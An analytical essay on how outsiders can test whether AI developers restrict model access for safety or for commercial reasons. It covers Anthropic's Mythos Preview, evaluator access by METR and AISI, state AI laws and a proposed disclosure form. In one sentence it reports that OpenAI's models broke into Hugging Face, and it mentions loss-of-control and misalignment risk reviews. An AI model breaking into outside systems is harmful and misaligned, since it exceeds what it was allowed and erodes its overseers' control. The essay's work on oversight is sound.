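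Costs that a company expects to earn back are the weakest evidence of a safety motive, because a company that only wants sales will pay them too. Anthropic's donations to open-source security, which it can't get back, are stronger evidence than its usage credits for Project Glasswing, even though it values the credits at $100 million, 25 times as much as the donations. Anthropic sets the price at which it counts the credits, so they probably cost it much less than that, and they may turn partners into paying customers.

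### The delay of Claude in 2022

CSET's main example of a costly signal from an AI company was Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022. Anthropic had an early version before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, but didn't release Claude until March 2023. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed the lost revenue as an installment cost. They thought the delay made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible, and contrasted the delay with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to encourage at other companies.

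Amodei gave a similar account on a podcast in February 2026. NDTV reports that he said Anthropic had worried about starting an arms race. He called the delay "very commercially expensive" because it probably gave other companies the lead in consumer AI, and he thought it had gained the world a few months.

The delay turned out to be expensive, but judging a company's motive requires knowing what cost it expected when it decided. In mid-2022, nobody knew that a chatbot would become one of the fastest-growing products in history. If Anthropic expected a small market, it thought it was giving up little. But few outsiders knew about the decision at the time, so it can't have brought Anthropic much immediate publicity.

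Anthropic's decision to end the delay is weaker evidence of its motive than its original decision to wait. Once ChatGPT was out, waiting could no longer prevent a race, so Anthropic's stated reason no longer applied. But a commercially motivated company that had just watched a rival attract millions of users would also have launched its own chatbot then.

Toner was on OpenAI's board when she co-wrote this praise of a competitor. Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a syndicated New York Times story, describes what followed. Altman phoned Toner and said the paper "could cause problems" while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating how OpenAI collected data. Toner called the paper merely academic and offered to write the board an apology. Altman accepted, and later emailed OpenAI's executives to say he had reprimanded her.

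People with knowledge of the calls said Altman then told other directors that Tasha McCauley, another board member, wanted Toner removed. McCauley said this was "absolutely false". OpenAI said this account differed significantly from Altman's memory of the conversations. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative.

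The board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. He was back within five days, and Toner left the board. In *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), Toner attributes the firing to years of dishonesty by Altman and describes the quarrel over the paper as one more example.

Altman's reaction suggests how valuable a reputation for caution can be, though none of this shows whether CSET read Anthropic's delay correctly. He thought a few pages of praise for a rival in a think-tank report could damage OpenAI. If such praise is that valuable, a developer can profit by earning it, and an outsider has to count it among the benefits that may offset the developer's losses from a restriction.

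The delay is also old. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince rival countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe two problems that apply to companies as well:

- **Type shift:** the sender's aims may change after it sends the signal, because new people take charge or the same people come to want something else.
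- **Power shift:** the stakes may grow until a cost that once seemed large no longer matters. An aggressive state could act with restraint while it is weak and break its promises once it is strong.

In 2022, Anthropic was a small company without a commercial chatbot. By June 2026, investors valued it at $965 billion. Its willingness to give up a modest sum in 2022 is weak evidence that it would give up billions now. Toner and McCauley concluded from their time at OpenAI that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Anthropic's own conduct under pressure had changed by February 2026, when it loosened its safety policy. Anthropic attributed the change to its competitors' behaviour, while AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quoted Heidy Khlaaf's view that the company was dropping a "veneer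 of safety".

### Comparing likelihoods

Evidence supports a safety motive only if it is more likely under that motive than under a commercial one. Evidence that fits a safety motive may fit a commercial one equally well.

Take Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview. One possibility is that the danger was enough, so Anthropic would have withheld the model without any commercial gain. The other is that Anthropic needed a commercial gain. An outsider can start with odds for the first possibility against the second, and update them with each piece of evidence:

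new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the danger was enough ÷ probability of the evidence if Anthropic needed a commercial gain)

The probabilities in this table are invented. Each row starts from even odds, or a 50% chance that the danger was enough.

| Evidence | Probability if the danger was enough | Probability if it needed a commercial gain | Ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
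| Anthropic warns publicly that the model is dangerous | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 53% |
| Anthropic follows a rule it published long before | 30% | 6% | 5 | 83% |
| Anthropic had no such rule | 70% | 94% | 0.74 | 43% |
| Anthropic turns away customers who would pay full price | 80% | 40% | 2 | 67% |

The warning barely changes the odds that the motive was safety, because a company that withheld a model for commercial reasons would very probably have issued the same warning. Such a company would want a respectable explanation, and might also benefit from public alarm in other ways. Techzine's *Anthropic’s AI fearmongering isn’t what it appears to be* argues, for example, that Anthropic wants to steer AI policy to control its own costs and keep newcomers out.

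A rule fixed in advance is much stronger evidence of a safety motive. A developer writing one can't know whether withholding a model will be profitable or ruinous when the rule applies, so a company that cares only about profit will rarely write a strict rule and then obey it. Many sincere developers don't write one either, so the lack of one counts only mildly against Anthropic.

Three of the four things in the table happened. Anthropic issued a warning, had no rule that required it to withhold the model, and turned customers away. If each is new information, the combined ratio is 1.12 × 0.74 × 2, or about 1.66, which raises a starting estimate of 50% to 62% and a sceptic's 20% to 29%.

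The calculation is most useful for finding where two people disagree. One might think exclusivity was such good publicity that even a profit-seeking Anthropic had a 70% chance of turning customers away, rather than 40%. That change lowers the result from 62% to 49%. They can then argue about the value of exclusivity instead of Anthropic's character.

Multiplying ratios goes wrong when pieces of evidence overlap. If Anthropic repeats its warning in ten interviews and an outsider multiplies the odds by 1.12 each time, 50% grows to about 75%. But a company that has issued a warning once will naturally repeat it. The overlap is often less obvious. AISI's tests and the academic benchmarks both found that Mythos Preview was unusually good at exploits. Once we know AISI's result, a similar benchmark result is likely whatever Anthropic's motive was, so it should add very little. Anthropic's short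 list of partners explains both why it turned customers away and why the model used only a small share of Anthropic's computing power, so those two facts also overlap.

Anthropic's refusal to use the exploits itself is weaker evidence of a safety motive than it seems. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz argues that the company could have used them and refused "great power". But a purely commercial company would also have refused, because breaking into the world's computers is a crime that would probably have destroyed it. The refusal is therefore about equally likely under either motive, which makes the likelihood ratio close to 1.

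Mowshowitz makes a better point by comparing the model with GPT-2, which OpenAI withheld out of general caution about what it might do. Anthropic instead named a specific danger. Outsiders can test a specific claim, so it is riskier to invent one.

### Seven tests of a safety reason

Each of these tests looks for something that a company would be less likely to do if safety were only an excuse.

| Test | What favours a safety motive | What fails the test |
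|---|---|---|
| Net cost | The developer expects to lose money even after counting every side benefit | The restriction pays for itself |
| Fit | The developer blocks the dangerous capability and little else | It blocks harmless work that competes with its business, or leaves the danger open |
| Prior commitment | It published the rule before it knew which model the rule would affect | It wrote the rule afterwards, or dropped it when obeying became expensive |
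| Conditions for release | It states conditions that others can check, and releases the model once it meets them | It names no conditions, keeps changing them, or meets them and still withholds the model |
| Access by need | It admits those who protect the most people or face the most danger, even if they can't pay | Users get in by paying more or by already being customers |
| Equal standards | It accepts for itself the rule it applies to rivals | Rivals with equally good safeguards face a stricter rule |
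| Outside checks | It lets independent people test its claims and publish unwelcome results | Outsiders have to take its word |

The tests differ in what *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls fakeability, meaning how easily a developer can send a signal without doing what the signal is supposed to indicate. It is hard to fake a large net loss, but much easier to add a children's hospital to a partner list. The paper also raises the problem of perverse incentives. Once outsiders reward developers for stating release conditions, for instance, a developer can state one it already knows it will meet.

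**Net cost** is hard to measure because outsiders rarely see a developer's forecasts, but they can sometimes check whether a restriction continues after a side benefit disappears. In 2026, Anthropic rented much more computing power and opened Mythos-class models to the public, but still blocked ordinary users from developing exploits. A chip shortage can't explain that narrower restriction, though fear of liability or of another government order still could.

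An outsider can judge **fit** using only the text of the rule and some knowledge of the danger. Blocking exploit development closely fits the danger of hacking. Anthropic's limit on help with building frontier models fit the company's stated reasons badly, because it treated careful and careless rivals alike.

**Prior commitment** has a history in AI policy. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes a framework in which a developer promises to take certain precautions if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability. The framework is meant to help developers prepare for risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily.

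Mythos Preview doesn't pass this test, because Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the decision. A participant in *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggested that the policy may have failed to stop a dangerous release, or that Anthropic may have seen a specific threat of a kind the policy did not address. Either way, Anthropic decided this case without a rule. It also put its rewritten policy into effect on 24 February, the day its staff began using an early version of the model, so even a cyber threshold in it would have come too late to count as a commitment made in ignorance.

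OpenAI does somewhat better with Astra. It had published its Critical threshold more than a year earlier, so it couldn't have invented it to suit the model. But it didn't describe the safeguards Astra needed until it announced that Astra had them.

Anthropic's **conditions for release** tied wider access to better safeguards. Willison found the resulting delay reasonable, but Anthropic never set a standard that outsiders could check.

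But Anthropic did release a public version in less than three months, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The release would have been stronger evidence of a safety motive if it had said in April, for example, that it would release the model once hired attackers had failed to obtain a working exploit in a thousand hours.

**Access by need** helps distinguish the two motives only when the applicants who most need the model are not the ones who can pay the most. JPMorganChase protects millions of customers and can easily afford the model, so its place on Anthropic's list fits both motives. A better test is whether a developer would choose a rural hospital with an outdated network over a hedge fund that wants to check its trading software. In June, Anthropic said it would next give priority to more providers of essential infrastructure and to software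 maintainers, many of whom could not afford the model's full price. Google's decision to give paying subscribers early access to Gemini 4 Argon fails the test, although a shortage of computing power may explain it.

The **equal standards** test identifies rules that restrain only other people. Anthropic kept its best model for its own frontier research while limiting everyone else's. By contrast, Amodei's proposed waiting period for AI systems that build their successors would bind Anthropic as well. Failing this test doesn't prove a commercial motive, since a developer may honestly believe it is more careful than its rivals, but an outsider has no reason to share that belief without evidence.

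An **outside check** counts only if the result could embarrass the developer. Anthropic took a risk by letting AISI test Mythos Preview, because AISI could have reported that the model was no better at attacks than Opus 4.6. A developer may have a good reason not to publish its evidence, since the details of an unrepaired flaw would help criminals, but it can still show them to testers in confidence.

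Counting how many of the seven tests a developer passes would be a mistake. A developer that publishes a rule in advance will often state its release conditions in the same document, so counting these as two independent passes would repeat the error with the ten interviews. One clear failure can also outweigh several easy passes. For example, a generous list of partners doesn't make up for a developer exempting its own products from a rule it calls essential for safety.

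### When belief and profit agree

Ben Thompson objects that looking for insincerity at Anthropic is pointless because the company believes what it says. In Stratechery, he accepts that Mythos was unusually capable and that a cautious release was justified. But he observes that every policy Anthropic derives from its beliefs also benefits its business, which he calls "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". He compares Anthropic to Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users and has often been right.

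Thompson finds this more worrying than cynicism. A cynic knows when an argument is an excuse. People who think that only they take the danger seriously can come to see their company's success as a safety measure, and then almost anything that helps the company seems justified.

This is a good reason not to rely on interviews or even private messages, which may show only that staff believe what the company says in public. It is less of a problem for the counterfactual question of what the company would do if belief and profit conflicted. Such conflicts do occur, as when Anthropic gave up sales in China or OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra just before its developer conference, but even then both companies had something to gain from caution. For most restrictions, outsiders have no such conflict to learn from, so they can't tell whether the motive is safety or profit.

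Thompson's view also risks fitting anything Anthropic does. If profitable caution is self-interest, and expensive caution is an investment in the brand, no behaviour could count in Anthropic's favour. A critic can avoid this problem by saying beforehand what would count. Thompson did this in June when he predicted that Anthropic would eventually train on its customers' stored data. Anthropic's later retreat doesn't settle whether he was right, but events could have contradicted him.

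Another objection is that mixed motives may be harmless, or even useful. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, argued that many regulations have both moral and commercial supporters, which makes them hard to repeal. He drew the idea from laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal alcohol while the legal sellers were shut.

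The bootleggers' support doesn't make a rule bad. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), describes how the US government closed millions of acres of federal forest to loggers to protect the northern spotted owl. Lumber prices soared, and the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which owned forests of its own, earned $86.6 million in one quarter, 81% more than a year earlier. The owls still kept their habitat. A safety team and a sales department can also agree to withhold a model, and the public may be safer for it. The restriction may last longer because neither group wants to end it.

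Yandle adds that bootleggers usually care about the details of a rule, while Baptists may care more about the principle. The bootleggers did not want people to drink less on Sundays. They wanted legal bars to close. His other examples show what to look for:

- The 1977 Clean Air Act required new coal-fired power plants to install expensive scrubbers whether or not they burned dirty coal. That removed much of the advantage of clean western coal, to the benefit of mines that produced dirty coal in the east. A rule about how much pollution a plant could emit would have fitted the danger better.
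- Environmental rules often set stricter limits for new factories than for existing ones, which protects established companies from newcomers.
- Weyerhaeuser hired biologists to search for owl habitat, but not on its own land.

The scrubbers fail the test of fit, and the other two fail the test of equal standards. An outsider can therefore accept that a developer profits from a restriction and still object to any part that serves only profit. Many critics of Fable 5, for example, objected to its hidden limit on AI research but not to its limit on biological weapons.

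### A sincere restriction can still be wrong

Passing all seven tests wouldn't show that a restriction did more good than harm. OpenAI may well have withheld GPT-2 out of real concern, which Mowshowitz considers reasonable for its time, but the model turned out to be nearly harmless.

A developer's motives matter little when the evidence of danger is public. Once AISI had tested Mythos Preview, for example, people could judge much of the danger without trusting Anthropic. But developers also make claims that nobody else can check, such as how well an unreleased safeguard works or how soon rivals will catch up. Those claims deserve less weight if the developer would make them even if they were false, as long as they were profitable. Motive also helps predict whether a restriction will survive a change in the market. A hospital needs to know that before it relies on the restriction to keep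 other people from having the model.

### "Access for all" is also a claim about motive

Developers who open their models often say they want to spread power or let everyone defend themselves. These reasons deserve the same scrutiny as safety reasons, because a company can profit from openness as easily as from caution.

Amazon had commercial reasons to publish the weights of Ergo, as did Moonshot with Kimi K3. Publishing probably cost each company little on net, so the releases provide almost no evidence about the companies' ideals.

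Meta's record is more revealing because its circumstances changed. As long as publishing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, doing so was weak evidence of a commitment to openness. Once Meta wanted to sell access to its models, it kept the best ones closed. Even its first commercial Llama licence, for Llama 2, required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release to ask Meta for permission. That clause hardly mattered to a university or a small bank, but it affected a handful of Meta's largest competitors and is hard to reconcile with the aim of access for everyone.

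OpenAI's record on prior commitment is no better. In April it objected to deciding centrally who may defend themselves, but by November its own programme had become quite selective. It may have learned that identity checks were too weak, which would be a good reason to change course. But an outsider who had taken the April statement as a promise would have been disappointed.

A developer would give convincing evidence of a commitment to openness if it published the weights of its best model when it had enough computers to serve every customer itself and no cloud business that would gain from the release. It would also let competitors use the weights on the same terms as everyone else, and disclose enough about the training data for others to check its claims.

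## Which records and outside checks can test a stated safety reason?

The best evidence of why a developer restricted a model is usually in its own files. Six kinds of record would help an outsider check the reason. This is roughly who could see each of them in late 2026:

| Record | Public | Regulators or invited evaluators | Stays inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results and methods | Scores and methods in system cards | Fuller versions of risk assessments | Most raw results |
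| Threshold decision and its date | The decision, usually at launch | Summaries of risk from internal use, sent to California every three months | Drafts and earlier discussions |
| Conditions for wider release | A general aim, such as better safeguards | The White House's testing framework | Any exact standard |
| Admission criteria and refusals | The criteria | Applications that Anthropic reviews with the US government | How many applicants it refused, and why |
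| Capacity and pricing forecasts | Current prices, and totals in securities filings | Some data on computing power | Expected demand for each model |
| Records of dissent | What staff choose to say openly | Whistleblowers' reports | Most objections and minutes |

Developers thus publish much more about the danger than about their own interests. This helps an outsider judge whether a restriction was justified, but it doesn't show whether safety was the developer's real reason. For example, a bank can read how well Mythos Preview wrote exploits, but not how many customers Anthropic thought it could serve.

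### Have developers kept earlier promises?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a short safety report, on 16 April. In 2023, Google and other companies had promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. Google told TechCrunch that it considered the March release experimental, but the public could already use the model. For three weeks, outsiders couldn't see what Google had tested.

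Anthropic changed its central promise openly. Its May 2025 policy described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without "safety and security measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels". Since the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has promised a delay only in narrow circumstances, which include clear evidence that no competitor is close. It thinks that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. That may be right, but the new promise is harder to check because an outsider now has to know how far Anthropic's rivals have got, as well as what Anthropic is doing.

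The rules also keep changing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists five changes to the policy since the previous report, including updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anyone checking a decision from June has to find the version of the policy that applied then.

The February rewrite weakened the promise but gave outsiders more evidence by introducing these periodic risk reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was sceptical of them at first but came to think that Anthropic was revealing alarming things it didn't have to disclose. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes one example, a gap in the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic had failed to notice for eleven months. A company can unintentionally break a promise about safeguards through a gap like this.

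In a comparable case, OpenAI may not have carried out a promise. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework, the document that California law requires. In it, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, counts these as three violations.

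OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It did assess the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, but the Midas Project says that framework doesn't assess loss of control, the danger that became most prominent after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. No court has ruled on the allegation. But OpenAI had no published tiers against which a reader could have tested its access decision on Astra.

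### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, has come closer than most outsiders to seeing the records a reader would need to test a stated safety reason. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time evaluators inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The evaluators interviewed employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it.

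METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The answer can affect access, because Anthropic's promise to delay a model depends partly on the company's threshold for automated research.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

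The public sentence therefore matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to 2 and how unsure the company was. METR could call this an understatement because it had read both versions. The understatement does not prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone.

The omission mattered because the company was near its own threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic declared the threshold met, although it cited what it expected from future models.

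METR's own estimate is much harder to check. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The public benchmark analysis gives about 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The judgement also rests on evidence that readers can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

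Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This safety reason also suits the company's business. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and defended them on commercial and safety grounds. METR was free to list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. METR said readers still have to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

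METR did not examine why Anthropic restricted any model, but the same method would work for that question. An evaluator could read the internal case for a restriction and the forecasts of revenue and computing power, then report whether they match the public reason, though this might miss a motive nobody wrote down.

### Who may publish what

METR's terms with Anthropic have improved. In September, METR (2026) drafted a summary for the Mythos 5.1 system card, and Anthropic could then review and edit it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but even an unused veto is a problem because outsiders would never hear of any reviews it stopped. In the November work, METR could disclose that Anthropic had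 used its right to redact and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

METR has also shown that it will criticise a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) found that the evidence Anthropic presented in February did not adequately support the company's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

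The two official testing bodies have different strengths.

| | Access | Independence | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Closed models by agreement with developers; open weights without asking | Part of the British government; sells no models | Has published results on Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Moonshot's models |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Models and safeguards before release; direct contact with developers' staff | Part of the Commerce Department, which ordered the ban on Fable 5 | Reportedly told by officials to pause its public reports on models |
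| METR | Internal data and staff, with Anthropic free to decline individual requests | Unpaid by Anthropic, but dependent on developers for access | Controls its conclusions; Anthropic can redact non-public information |

AISI is the most useful of the three for checking whether a model is dangerous, because readers can see its results and it has no product to protect. CAISI may know more about a particular release, but the public can't use findings that stay inside the government to judge a developer's reason, and neither body's tests can show the developer's motive.

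METR doesn't appear to depend on developers for money. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026. But it has received access and free use of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and a developer that dislikes one report can refuse to cooperate on the next. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve while the developer decides what an evaluator can see.

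Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify, a problem that better access alone won't solve. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, recommends that outside investigators concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Readers could then also tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Access decisions have the same problem. Without a standard for "ready", no auditor could have tested Anthropic's April claim that its safeguards weren't ready.

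### What the law adds

The three state laws don't require a developer to explain why it gave one group access and refused another, but they do create records that could expose a false explanation.

Since January 2026, **California's SB 53** has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. With each new model, they must also publish a report that states the general restrictions on the model's use but need not explain them. They can redact trade secrets and security details if they keep the full text for five years. The law also protects whistleblowers, so staff who disagreed with a decision can more safely report a serious danger.

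SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for honest and reasonable mistakes. This ban comes closest to covering a developer's stated safety reason. A developer could break it by claiming to withhold a model because of a catastrophic danger that its own tests had ruled out. If the danger was real but the developer withheld the model mainly because it was short of chips, the ban would probably not apply, because the statement about risk would be true.

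The law has two weaknesses. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, points out that developers have to follow rules they choose themselves, so a vague framework is legally safer than a precise one. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small, since Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eleven minutes in the second quarter of 2026.

**New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

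**Illinois's SB 315** also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. An auditor could catch a developer that ignored its own rules on release. But a developer that restricts a model when no rule requires it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, hasn't broken any rules, so the auditor may have no reason to ask why.

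Investigators can demand documents that these laws don't make public. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes reports in late September 2026 of a widening Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation into OpenAI and other developers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency later confirmed it had issued subpoenas. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It can act against deceptive business practices, which could include a false safety claim that influenced customers. Nothing reported so far suggests that it is investigating the reasons for access decisions.

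A subpoena doesn't guarantee useful records, either. California served one on OpenAI on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued the company in November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

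The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. The allegations concern how OpenAI tested models, not who could use them. The suit relies on California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. In principle, a similar suit could challenge a false reason for a restriction by comparing a developer's public assurances with its internal conduct.

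### What companies tell investors

Securities filings are useful because investors can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement for a share sale, and a deliberate one can be a crime. Anthropic therefore had a stronger reason to be accurate in its October filing than in a blog post. It also declared in an amended filing that it had met its threshold for automated research.

Filings are most informative about the commercial side of a decision. If Anthropic told investors that a shortage of computing power had limited what it could sell in the spring, that would be much stronger evidence for the capacity explanation for Mythos Preview than a rival's memo. But lawyers fill these documents with warnings about everything that might go wrong, so a general remark that restrictions could reduce revenue would be weak evidence.

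In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), a case about a merger, the US Supreme Court held that courts can test directors' stated reasons for a decision against evidence such as company records. But directors who hid their motive were liable only if their statement also misled shareholders about its subject, which in that case was the value of the deal. By analogy, a developer that truthfully described a dangerous model might face no liability for leaving out that it was also short of chips.

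### A form for checking one restriction

Developers could supply much of the information needed to test their safety reasons by publishing a one-page form with each major restriction. Some answers could help attackers, so the form needs a public section and a section that only an independent evaluator sees.

| What the developer publishes | Security objection | What only the evaluator sees |
|---|---|---|
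| The capability it blocks, with test scores and methods | Details could show attackers what to try | Prompts, working exploits and unrepaired flaws |
| The rule it applied, when it wrote the rule, and when it made the decision | News of a dangerous unreleased model could attract thieves | The decision itself, until the model is secure |
| The result that would allow wider release, and the next review date | Attackers could prepare for the date or study the test | The test questions |
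| Who may apply, and how many applicants it accepted and refused on each ground | Names would give thieves a list of targets, and detailed grounds could help impostors | Names and individual decisions |
| Whether it had the computing power for a general release, and whether it expected to lose money by restricting access | Little risk of misuse, though exact figures could help rivals and reveal where the computers are | Forecasts of revenue, demand and capacity |
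| Whether staff formally objected, and on what general grounds | An objection may describe a weakness in the safeguards | The objections, without names where possible |

The security objection to disclosing the fifth line is the weakest, and developers are least likely to volunteer that line. A yes-or-no answer would reveal little to a rival, and the evaluator could check it against the forecasts. The sixth line needs some care because employees may stop putting objections in writing if they expect outsiders to read them.

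A company officer should sign the form, and a false answer should carry a penalty, as it would in a securities filing. The evaluator should then state which lines it checked and whether the developer removed anything from its findings.

For Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic could have filled in the first line from what it had already published. It would have had to write on the second line that no rule required the decision. It had named better safeguards as the condition for wider release, but on the third line it would have had to either say how good those safeguards needed to be or admit that it didn't yet know.
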